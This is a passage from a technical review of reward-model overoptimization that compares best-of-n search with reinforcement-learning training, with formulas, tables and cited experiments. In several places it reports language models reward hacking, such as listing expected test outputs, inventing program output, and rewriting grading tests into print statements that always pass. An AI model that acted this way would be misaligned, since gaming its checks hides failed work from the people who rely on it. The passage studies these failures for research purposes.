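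Correcting for length only partly fixed the exploit. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, exact search produced many that were barely longer than that. Dividing each translation's score by its length worked better. On the part of the test set where they could run this search, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, but plain beam search scored slightly higher, at 37.0.

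The score was the network's own probability, which nobody had trained to measure quality. A reward model should be harder to exploit, since it learns from people's judgements of whole answers.

### Best-of-n with learned reward models

Using a reward model to pick among a chatbot's answers can fail badly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this with a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B, and an open reward model, OASST. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent as more answers were drawn, then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers per problem. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics, it fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

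One of the problems shows what kind of answer the reward model scored highly. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers set out its reasoning in numbered steps, but it took half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's and arrived at 50 pounds.

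Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a theoretical account of why quality turns. Let quality run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the reward model's typical error (its root mean square) on the chatbot's ordinary answers. Let C measure how rarely the chatbot gives the good answers that the company hopes to find. Once n is large enough compared with C, the quality lost by best-of-n is at most a constant times

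C × log(1/ε) / n + ε × √n.

The first term shrinks as the company draws more answers, because a good one is more likely to be among them. The second grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare answers, on which the reward model may be far less accurate than it is on average. This is a worst-case bound, and Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss does grow as ε√n. Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can lose on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method would lose about ε if C is small. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

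Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, as n grows, average quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose an answer at rank v on the reward model's scale has quality v − v^10 + v^100, so that the ranking is right for most answers, wrong near the top and right again at the very top. The best of 4 answers then has an average quality of 0.55, the best of 25 has 0.45, and the best of 1,000 has 0.92. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. Unless a company knows that this condition is met, it can't be sure that quality will keep falling once it starts to fall.

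The harm best-of-n does depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers to each GSM8K problem from another small chatbot, Phi-3-Mini, and compared the accuracy of the answer the reward model scored highest with that of a single sampled answer.

| Reward model | Size (weights) | Change in accuracy, best-of-n | Change in accuracy, Huang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
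| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Search left the company worse off only with the weakest reward model. With the two largest, drawing thousands of samples produced a clear gain, and plain best-of-n did about as well as the safer method. These figures are for a single large n, so performance could have been higher at a smaller one. GSM8K problems also have answers that are either right or wrong, which Huang and colleagues suspect makes best-of-n look better than it would on tasks such as judging a full proof.

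The evidence from robots is similarly mixed. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated arm. The policy proposes up to 75 short movements, a second simulation predicts each one's outcome, and the robot carries out the one with the best score for progress and safety before choosing again. They introduced errors into the predictions by misplacing objects in the second simulation by around ten centimetres or making its arm too weak or too strong.

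Over 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. Accurate predictions would have raised it to 49.8 percent. In some groups of tasks, though, safe completion fell sharply as candidates were added. In one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with misplaced objects, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised the predicted score while the accurate score of the same movements fell slightly, and safe completion dropped from 32 to 20 percent. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups after seeing the results, and each figure is based on only 50 attempts. In some other groups, safe completion fell and then recovered.

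Their most telling result came from a set of recorded decisions, to which they applied a stricter rule that considers only movements the simulation predicts to be safe. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. A larger search turns up more unsafe movements that the simulation predicts to be safe, and no filter that relies on the same simulation can catch them.

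### Remedies at inference time

The simplest remedy is to search less. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune calculates the n at which average quality peaks, but it requires a sample of answers scored either on the true objective or by a gold reward, a stronger scorer that stands in for that objective. The company could pay people to rate one batch of answers and use the resulting n until the chatbot or the reward model changes.

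A second option is to search just as widely but choose less greedily. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to

e^(λ × score).

At λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with the gold reward except among the top 5 percent, where they reversed the relationship. With about 50 or more samples, a well-chosen λ gave a gold reward about 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Selection helped up to a point with some of these proxies, and tuning λ or n kept the gain, while with others the best setting was no selection.

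For the robots, soft selection from 75 candidates raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it was too strong. With misplaced objects, the gain was only about one point. Both results with the wrong arm strength are higher than the 49.8 percent that Khattar and colleagues got by always taking the top scorer under accurate predictions. The differences are small enough to be partly chance, but even the accurate score was a proxy, because it was based on only the next five control steps.

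Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its output distribution comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. A company could therefore use it to preview roughly what such training would aim for, without changing the chatbot's weights.

Huang and colleagues' method, inference-time pessimism, limits how much more likely any answer can become. It uses the sampled scores to set a threshold, then goes through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. In ordinary best-of-n, n determines both how many answers are drawn and how strongly the method favours high scores. Inference-time pessimism controls the second with a separate constant, β, so drawing more answers doesn't increase its reliance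 on the reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β their method loses only about as much quality as the reward model's error makes unavoidable, and that this guarantee holds however large n becomes. Choosing β well still requires some knowledge of how large that error is.

Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative, because it restrains every unusual answer whether or not the reward model is wrong about it. Their own method, which they call caution, adjusts the scores one answer at a time. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features (the numbers it computes partway through reading an answer) on the chatbot's ordinary output. The small network does well on familiar kinds of answer and poorly on strange ones. The company then picks the answer with the highest

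score − λ × prediction error,

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty.

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy from 79.3 to 82.6 percent, and accuracy at 512 answers from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. The wrong answer to the laundry problem dropped from first place to 996th. The method worked less well when the small network learned the features too well, because it could then also reproduce the features of strange answers. Predicting the features of a random network, a common way to detect novelty, helped much less.

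Caution favours answers that look familiar, which are not always better. Part of its success on GSM8K came from preferring answers in the required format, which the laundry answer had ignored. On BigBench-Hard, Yu and colleagues got their best result, 22.1 percent at 512 answers, by dropping the reward model and picking the most familiar answer. Combining the reward model with the penalty for unfamiliar answers gave 11.0 percent. Using the reward model's scores on those tasks was worse than not using them, and the penalty could only partly make up for this.

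## How training builds a proxy's errors into a policy

Best-of-n sampling exploits the reward model's errors separately for each question. Training can change the chatbot's weights so that it develops habits that exploit those errors, and these habits affect every later answer.

### One training update

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The chatbot writes several answers to one prompt, say 16, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage,

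advantage = (score − average of the 16 scores) / standard deviation of the 16 scores,

and changes the weights φ:

φ ← φ + η × average of [advantage × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)].

Here π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the chatbot gives that answer, ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that would raise that probability fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Answers that scored above the group's average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Practical versions also limit how far a single update can move the policy.

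GRPO reinforces an accepted answer more strongly when few others in its group are accepted. Suppose the scorer can only accept or reject each answer. If it accepts eight of the 16, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1. If it accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of 3.9, even if the scorer accepted it by mistake. If it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero and the chatbot learns nothing from the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scorers, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes.

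Repeated updates explain why quality rises and then falls in the earlier example. The average proxy score starts at 0.55, so answers A (0.62) and C (0.64) are above average and B (0.48) is below. Suppose each answer's log-probability grows in proportion to its score minus the average. B nearly disappears first, and average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86. By then the average score is almost the same as A's, so A's log-probability almost stops growing, but C's continues to grow because C scores 0.02 more. C takes about five times as long to overtake A as B took to disappear. Quality has fallen to 0.65 by then and is still falling. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would speed up this last stage, because the scores differ very little once B is gone.

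Training itself therefore optimizes against the proxy. If the company trains on 10,000 prompts with 16 answers each, the reward model scores 160,000 answers, and all those scores shape the single set of weights used to answer every later question.

### Shared and prompt-specific error

The reward model's error has two parts:

proxy score = true quality + shared error + prompt-specific error.

Shared error follows the same pattern across many prompts, such as extra points for a confident tone. Prompt-specific error is limited to one prompt and response, so it has no pattern to learn. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an AI judge's scores in nearly the same way, as true reward plus bias plus noise, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

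Best-of-n exploits both parts of the error because it compares only total scores. In the earlier bell-curve example, error contributed 2.29 points to the score of the best of 1,000 answers. If shared patterns account for a quarter of the error's variance, they contribute 0.57 of those points and prompt-specific error contributes the other 1.72.

A trained policy responds to new prompts using what it learned from earlier ones. When the reward model overrates a confident tone on many prompts, the resulting updates add up because they push the weights in roughly the same direction. Prompt-specific errors push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. Over T updates, the shared effect grows in proportion to T, while the unrelated effects grow only in proportion to √T. If each kind of error contributes one unit per update, 10,000 updates produce a shared effect of 10,000 units and an unrelated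 effect of about 100. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives these rates for shared signal and sampling noise in the training of robot policies. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that features correlated with reward accumulate as a language model samples fresh answers, while other variation cancels.

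The correct answer also differs from prompt to prompt, but it follows from the question, so a policy can learn to work it out. Nothing in the question predicts a prompt-specific error, so there is good reason to expect training to filter out some of the error that search exploits.

Some of the best evidence comes from programming problems. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, made 325 training runs with small language models. In one set of runs, a program could earn full reward by passing a few example tests printed in the prompt. At first, most programs that passed only those tests were genuine but wrong attempts at a solution. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate. A wrong attempt that happens to pass is probably specific to its problem, whereas listing the outputs works on every problem of this kind.

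In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with deliberate random or systematic errors. Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic errors did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent because the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the output.

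### An exploit in one answer per thousand

Suppose an exploit appears in one of every 1,000 answers the chatbot writes, and the reward model always gives it the top score. Best-of-16 sampling then returns the exploit on 1.6 percent of prompts (1 − 0.999^16 ≈ 0.016), and best-of-1,000 returns it on 63 percent.

Now suppose the company trains on 10,000 prompts with 16 answers each. At its starting rate, the exploit appears about 160 times. The effect of training then depends on whether those answers all use the same trick.

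| Method | Exploit rate if the trick is shared | Exploit rate if it is prompt-specific |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no optimization | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| Trained policy, new prompts | up to 100% | about 0.1% |

If the exploit transfers, each encounter makes it more likely on every prompt, including those the chatbot has not seen. The chatbot then uses it more often, which leads to more encounters. With this feedback, each encounter would need to raise the odds of the exploit by only about 0.63 percent for it to reach half of all answers by the end of the run. The run would include about 1,100 encounters instead of 160, most of them near the end. Nine tenths of the way through, the exploit would still appear in only about 1 percent of answers, so a company that checked a few dozen could easily miss it.

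If the exploits on different prompts are unrelated accidents, the 160 pushes have no common direction and cancel out in training. The chatbot then produces exploits on new prompts about as often as it did before training. Best-of-1,000 sampling would still find an exploit on most prompts.

### Where the assumptions fail

The argument assumes that the policy has too little capacity to memorize the reward model's mistakes on each training prompt, and that customers ask new questions.

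The first assumption is doubtful if taken literally. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that a small set of weights added to their smallest model could store between 2 and 3.4 bits of random text per added weight. A scorer that only accepts or rejects supplies at most one bit per answer, so the company's run would supply at most 160,000 bits (20 kilobytes), which a hundred thousand added weights could hold.

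The way reinforcement learning gets its information limits memorization more. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit numbers in the training data and trained the same added weights in two ways. Training to copy the answers stored 92 percent of the secret information. Reinforcement learning with GRPO stored none, because the model seldom wrote the right number and so seldom earned a reward for it.

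Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, and raised a model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 parameters to copy solutions raised it to 83 percent. Since 26 bytes cannot hold separate details for thousands of problems, the gain must have come from something the problems share. A model might need just as few parameters to learn a habit that fools a reward model on every prompt.

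Models memorize answers more easily when training repeats a few prompts. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight mathematics problems. A Llama model came close to its highest training reward after 55 updates and gained 10.8 percentage points on a separate test. A Qwen model with extra mathematical training took 302 updates but gained 29.7 points. On a larger set of problems, Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 90 percent of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer to each problem. Llama's training reward barely changed, which suggests that it was learning the wrong answers one by one. Its test accuracy fell once at least half of the answers were wrong. The model would repeat these memorized errors if a customer asked one of the training questions. On new questions, it would do worse because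 it had learned less that is useful.

Even then, updates from one prompt affect others. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a model using an answer key with wrong answers for half of the problems. At first the model's accuracy rose about equally on both halves, because what it learned from the correctly keyed problems carried over to the others. Later its accuracy on the wrongly keyed problems fell behind. They also point out that the effect of a wrong answer in the key depends on the policy. If the model never writes that answer, every attempt gets the same reward and the prompt is wasted. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the mistake.

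Shared errors can also be hard to tell apart from prompt-specific ones in practice. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of wrong labels, with measurable losses when 20 to 30 percent of labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a model trained with flipped rewards on 40 percent of the questions still reached 72.0 percent accuracy, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. They attribute the difference to the type of noise, because the wrong labels in the first case came from the model's own mistakes, while the flips in the second were random. A model's mistakes probably follow patterns, so a policy can learn a shared error from training on wrong labels that look unrelated.

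Random error has a cost too. If the checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, the average training signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

A checker that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones leaves 70 percent of the signal (J = 0.7). In theory, the policy still learns in the right direction as long as J is positive. But with a fixed training budget, slower learning can produce a worse chatbot, and one Llama model in the survey collapsed when only 30 percent of rewards were flipped.

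### Three sources of training answers

The company can train its chatbot on human demonstrations, on the outputs of a search, or on the proxy reward itself. It uses the reward model at a different point in each method.

With demonstrations, people write good answers and the chatbot learns to imitate them. Unless the company uses the reward model to decide which demonstrations to keep, the reward model's errors do not affect this training. The chatbot may still pick up the writers' faults, and the probability it learns to assign to an answer is still an imperfect measure of quality, as the empty translations showed.

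When a chatbot is trained on search outputs, the reward model affects training by selecting the winning answers. Suppose the company samples 16 answers to each old question and trains the chatbot to copy the best. If the one-in-a-thousand exploit is shared, it appears in 1.6 percent of the winning answers. A perfect imitator would use it on 1.6 percent of new questions, so one round of copying adds nothing to the effect of the search. But if the company then searches with the new chatbot and trains on those winners, the rate rises to 23 percent. After a third round it reaches 98 percent, because three rounds of best of 16 are equivalent to one round of best of 4,096.

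Even a small amount of exploitation in copied answers can affect later training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which developers first trained six models to copy worked solutions, only 1.2 percent of which exploited the scorer. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six began exploiting within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed. Without the copying stage, two of eight models learned to exploit, but their true performance levelled off. These samples are too small to show that copying makes exploitation more common. Using true rather than proxy reward to filter exploiting solutions out of the copied data eliminated the inherited behaviour.

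When a chatbot is trained on the proxy reward, every update uses the reward model's scores. Those scores change which answers the chatbot writes next, and the reward model then scores the new answers. This is the same loop as repeated search and copying, but in thousands of much smaller steps.

### Why true performance turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically how training on a proxy can first help and then harm. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Multiplying each of these weighted frequencies by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's total reward, or return. Each policy can then be treated as a point in a space, and each reward function as a direction in that space. The angle θ between the proxy reward's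 direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree.

Frequencies can't be negative and must fit how the environment works, so the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and turns to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true return, and the same can happen at each further face.

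Similarly, in the example with three answers, once answer B's frequency reaches zero, the only way left to raise the score is to replace A with C.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is in small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent has to reach a corner. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions, then optimized each proxy more and more strongly. True return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Each run optimized a policy for a single known environment, so the fall did not depend on generalizing to new cases. It also did not require a neural network or heavy-tailed errors.

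The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. The proxy's gain per unit of movement shrinks as training goes on, because each turn takes the path further from the proxy's own direction. If the company knows that the angle is at most θ, it should stop when

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × greatest possible gain per unit of distance.

With θ = 30 degrees, that means stopping when the rate of gain has dropped to half its maximum, because beyond that point at least one possible true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy would start to fall.

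The rule prevented a fall in true return in every experiment, but because it guards against the worst case, it often stopped training while the true return was still rising. On average, it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the real angle exceeds that limit, the policy can do as badly as one trained without the rule. The company could estimate the angle by paying people to rate answers, but measuring how often a chatbot would produce every possible answer is impractical. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from samples, which they expect to be resource-intensive and noisy in large environments.

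### Which exploits training finds

A policy cannot learn from an answer that it never writes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that the starting policy limits what training can explore, and this applies to exploits as well. Ordinary training is therefore as unlikely as best-of-n to find the string that Kwa and colleagues found with gradients.

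But training can make rare exploits more common. Suppose an exploit combines two phrases that each appear independently in one answer per thousand. Both appear together in one answer per million, so best of 1,000 finds the combination on 0.1 percent of prompts. If the first phrase raises the score by itself, training can make it common, and the combination then appears in about one answer per thousand. Best-of-n keeps sampling from the original chatbot, where the combination stays at one answer per million.

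Wang, Hao and colleagues studied which exploits a policy finds early. They trained a small model against an AI judge and added a bonus for one chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, after 68 to 478 updates. Training reinforces features that accompany good answers, and the timing varied with how common the feature was in successful answers relative to failed ones during the first 60 updates. Exploitation began between updates 68 and 116 when the feature was about equally common in both, and at update 460 or later when its odds were only a little over half as high in successful answers.

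Once discovered, an exploit spread at a rate that depended partly on how hard it was to produce. When asked directly, the model could produce the rewarded words every time but a rewarded format only 66 percent of the time, and exploitation of that format grew more slowly. Two runs showed no exploitation, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to find in time.

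Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern using three-word fragments as triggers that their checker always accepted. Common triggers that appeared with wrong answers led to collapse, while those that appeared with right answers usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers that appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear, because training on the real task made them even rarer. So the one-in-a-thousand exploit might not take over, even though it always wins when it appears.

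More exploration makes training more likely to find an exploit. Deng and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 64 and found that with larger groups, exploits could reach half of all answers sooner. If one answer in a thousand is an exploit, a group of 64 has a 6.2 percent chance of containing at least one, compared with 1.6 percent for a group of 16. The starting rate alone was a poor predictor of timing, since some models that exploited more before training took longer to reach the halfway mark. Exploitation also took hold sooner when training started with easy problems than with many other prompt orders, perhaps because the hard problems that came later produced few correct answers to compete with the exploits.

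Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this competition more directly. They let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their programs. For about ten updates, the models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own programs failed the new ones. The models then went back to solving the problems, with little success. After about 25 updates, they returned to the tests and replaced them with print statements that always passed.

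The advantage formula helps explain why exploitation returned. An exploit has an advantage of 3.9 when it is the only accepted answer in a group of 16, but only 0.9 when eight correct answers are also accepted. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, exploitation returned sooner, and tighter limits brought it back sooner still. When they switched to easier problems, one of the two models solved enough of them honestly that it never went back to rewriting the tests, while the other solved fewer and did go back.

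## Experiments that compare the two on the same proxy

Researchers have compared search and training on the same proxy, or nearly the same one, to find out which does more damage. Their answers differ, partly because they measured different things.

### Ways to measure proneness

Suppose the company uses the same reward model for best-of-100 sampling and for a training run. It then pays people to rate some of the answers on the same scale as the reward model's scores. The results below are invented.

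| Measure | Best of 100 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in proxy score | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Rise in true quality | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.6 | 30 |
| Shortfall per point of score | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Shortfall per nat | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Largest rise in quality at any setting | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Seriously wrong answers | 1% | 2% |

The shortfall, meaning the rise in score that isn't matched by a rise in quality, is 0.8 points for sampling and 1.5 for training. Sampling is less prone to Goodhart failure per point of score and gives fewer seriously wrong answers, but training is less prone per nat, by a factor of more than four, and its best setting gives better answers than sampling's best.

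The right measure depends on what the company can observe. If it can rate answers regularly and stop at the best setting, it should look at the peak. If it sees only scores, it should look at the shortfall per point, which measures how much of a rise in score to believe. A company that gives medical advice may care mostly about its worst answers, which averages can hide. The shortfall per nat is the least useful of these measures, because KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing methods.

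A comparison by total compute also depends on how many questions the chatbot answers. Suppose the training run uses as much compute as writing 10 million answers. Best-of-100 writes 99 extra answers per question, so training uses less compute overall only if the chatbot answers more than about 101,000 questions before the company replaces it.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Most later work starts from the comparison that Gao and colleagues made in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the answer that the gold model scored higher as the better one. They kept 10 percent of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimized a chatbot with 1.2 billion weights against each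 proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold reward changed.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values, so the coefficients can't be compared across methods. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several. They chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the gold reward well when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

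The curves show that, relative to where each method peaks, reinforcement learning loses its gain more slowly than best-of-n. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses its whole gain at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal error, and the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional error. Larger reward models had smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, so a larger one helped almost entirely by slowing the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

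The size of the chatbot had little effect on overoptimization. A chatbot with 6 billion weights started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

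Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold reward and to bring it down again. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so even with 60,000 samples it stays fairly close to the original chatbot. In training, each update starts from the policy that the last update produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Malik and colleagues still consider comparisons between best-of-n and training valid in some contexts, since researchers can calculate the divergence of both. But a company that judged the methods by shortfall per nat of divergence could wrongly conclude that training is much gentler.

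The methods look much more alike when optimization is measured by proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed a higher proxy score to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but its gold reward then reached a higher peak. Best-of-n was therefore less prone to Goodhart failures at low proxy scores, while reinforcement learning gave the better result if training could be stopped at the peak.

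The early gap is some evidence against the idea that training filters out prompt-specific error. If filtering were the main difference between the methods, training should have had the smaller gap from the start. The higher peak fits the idea better, but it could have other causes. For example, training could have made the chatbot often give good answers that the original rarely gave.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their training without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point. A penalized run followed the same curve but ended earlier on it, much like stopping the training early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two grew. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

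They also calculate the effect of dividing training into k equal stages and training a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each. Under their formula, the final gold reward would rise by β × d × log k. Fresh reward models would recover some of the loss from extremal error but none from regressional error. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which they did not test.

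These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model.

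The gold model thus rated the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. The experiment controls for the starting chatbot and the reward model, but it measures true quality with another reward model from the same family. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the experiment counts that error as quality. Gao and colleagues list these correlated errors among the limits of their study, along with the difference between what labels record and what people want.

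### The target of training, without the training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data limits what optimization can achieve. They prove an upper limit for a simple model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

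Two things limit the gain. First, a policy that moves K nats from a starting point that ignores quality can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the quality of any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers among those 2M. If all of them are relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this second limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Once K is larger than about log(pM), the comparisons provide no more information for further optimization to use.

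Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They had a chatbot write 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, then selected from these answers by best-of-n and by exponential tilting. Tilting weights each answer by e^(λ × proxy score), as soft best-of-n does. This approximates the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly, so they did not have to train a policy. A larger λ corresponds to a weaker penalty.

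The highest gold reward that each method reached closely followed √(log M). With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1 percent under tilting. With the largest proxy, it accounted for 97.2 and 97.0 percent. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fit for the smallest proxy dropped to around 95 percent for both methods. A formula with log M in place of √(log M) fit the smallest proxy about equally well, so the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the larger proxies.

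These figures show that the two methods improve in the same way with more data, but not that they reach the same quality, because each fit has its own starting level and slope. Some of the similarity follows from the design. Both methods rank the same 8,192 answers by the same scores, and with a large enough λ, tilting returns the same answer as best-of-8,192.

Aouad and colleagues therefore compare best-of-n with the target of training. A trained policy may fall short of that target on some prompts, carry a habit over to prompts where it does harm, or make a rare exploit common. The study leaves out these effects, which could make amortized optimization better or worse than search. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing trained policies in future work.

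### Training on comparisons and on selected answers

Direct preference methods train a policy on the comparisons themselves and skip the reward model. For each pair of answers, they adjust the weights so that the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. In effect the policy becomes its own reward model, in which an answer's score is proportional to

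log(new probability / original probability).

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summarizing online posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights under seven limits on KL divergence, and had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with human ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With loose limits, the models performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers and stops rewarding larger margins, was less prone to this decline than the other two methods.

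These methods overoptimize even though they do not score fresh answers from the policy during training, so overoptimization does not require the feedback loop of reinforcement learning. A model can learn an exploit from the comparisons alone. For example, models with less capacity relied more on the length of a summary.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to their results, and it had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Since either formula can describe a trained policy over the range that Rafailov and colleagues measured, the two formulas are poor evidence that search and training fail in different ways. Their experiment did not include search, so it cannot rank the two methods.

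*Back to Basics* (2024) compares RAFT, which trains a policy to copy the highest-scoring answers from a search, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, using the same reward model. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers. It reached higher reward scores than RAFT and won more quality comparisons, with about the same fluency. Its higher scores therefore did not come with lower judged quality, at least over the range tested.

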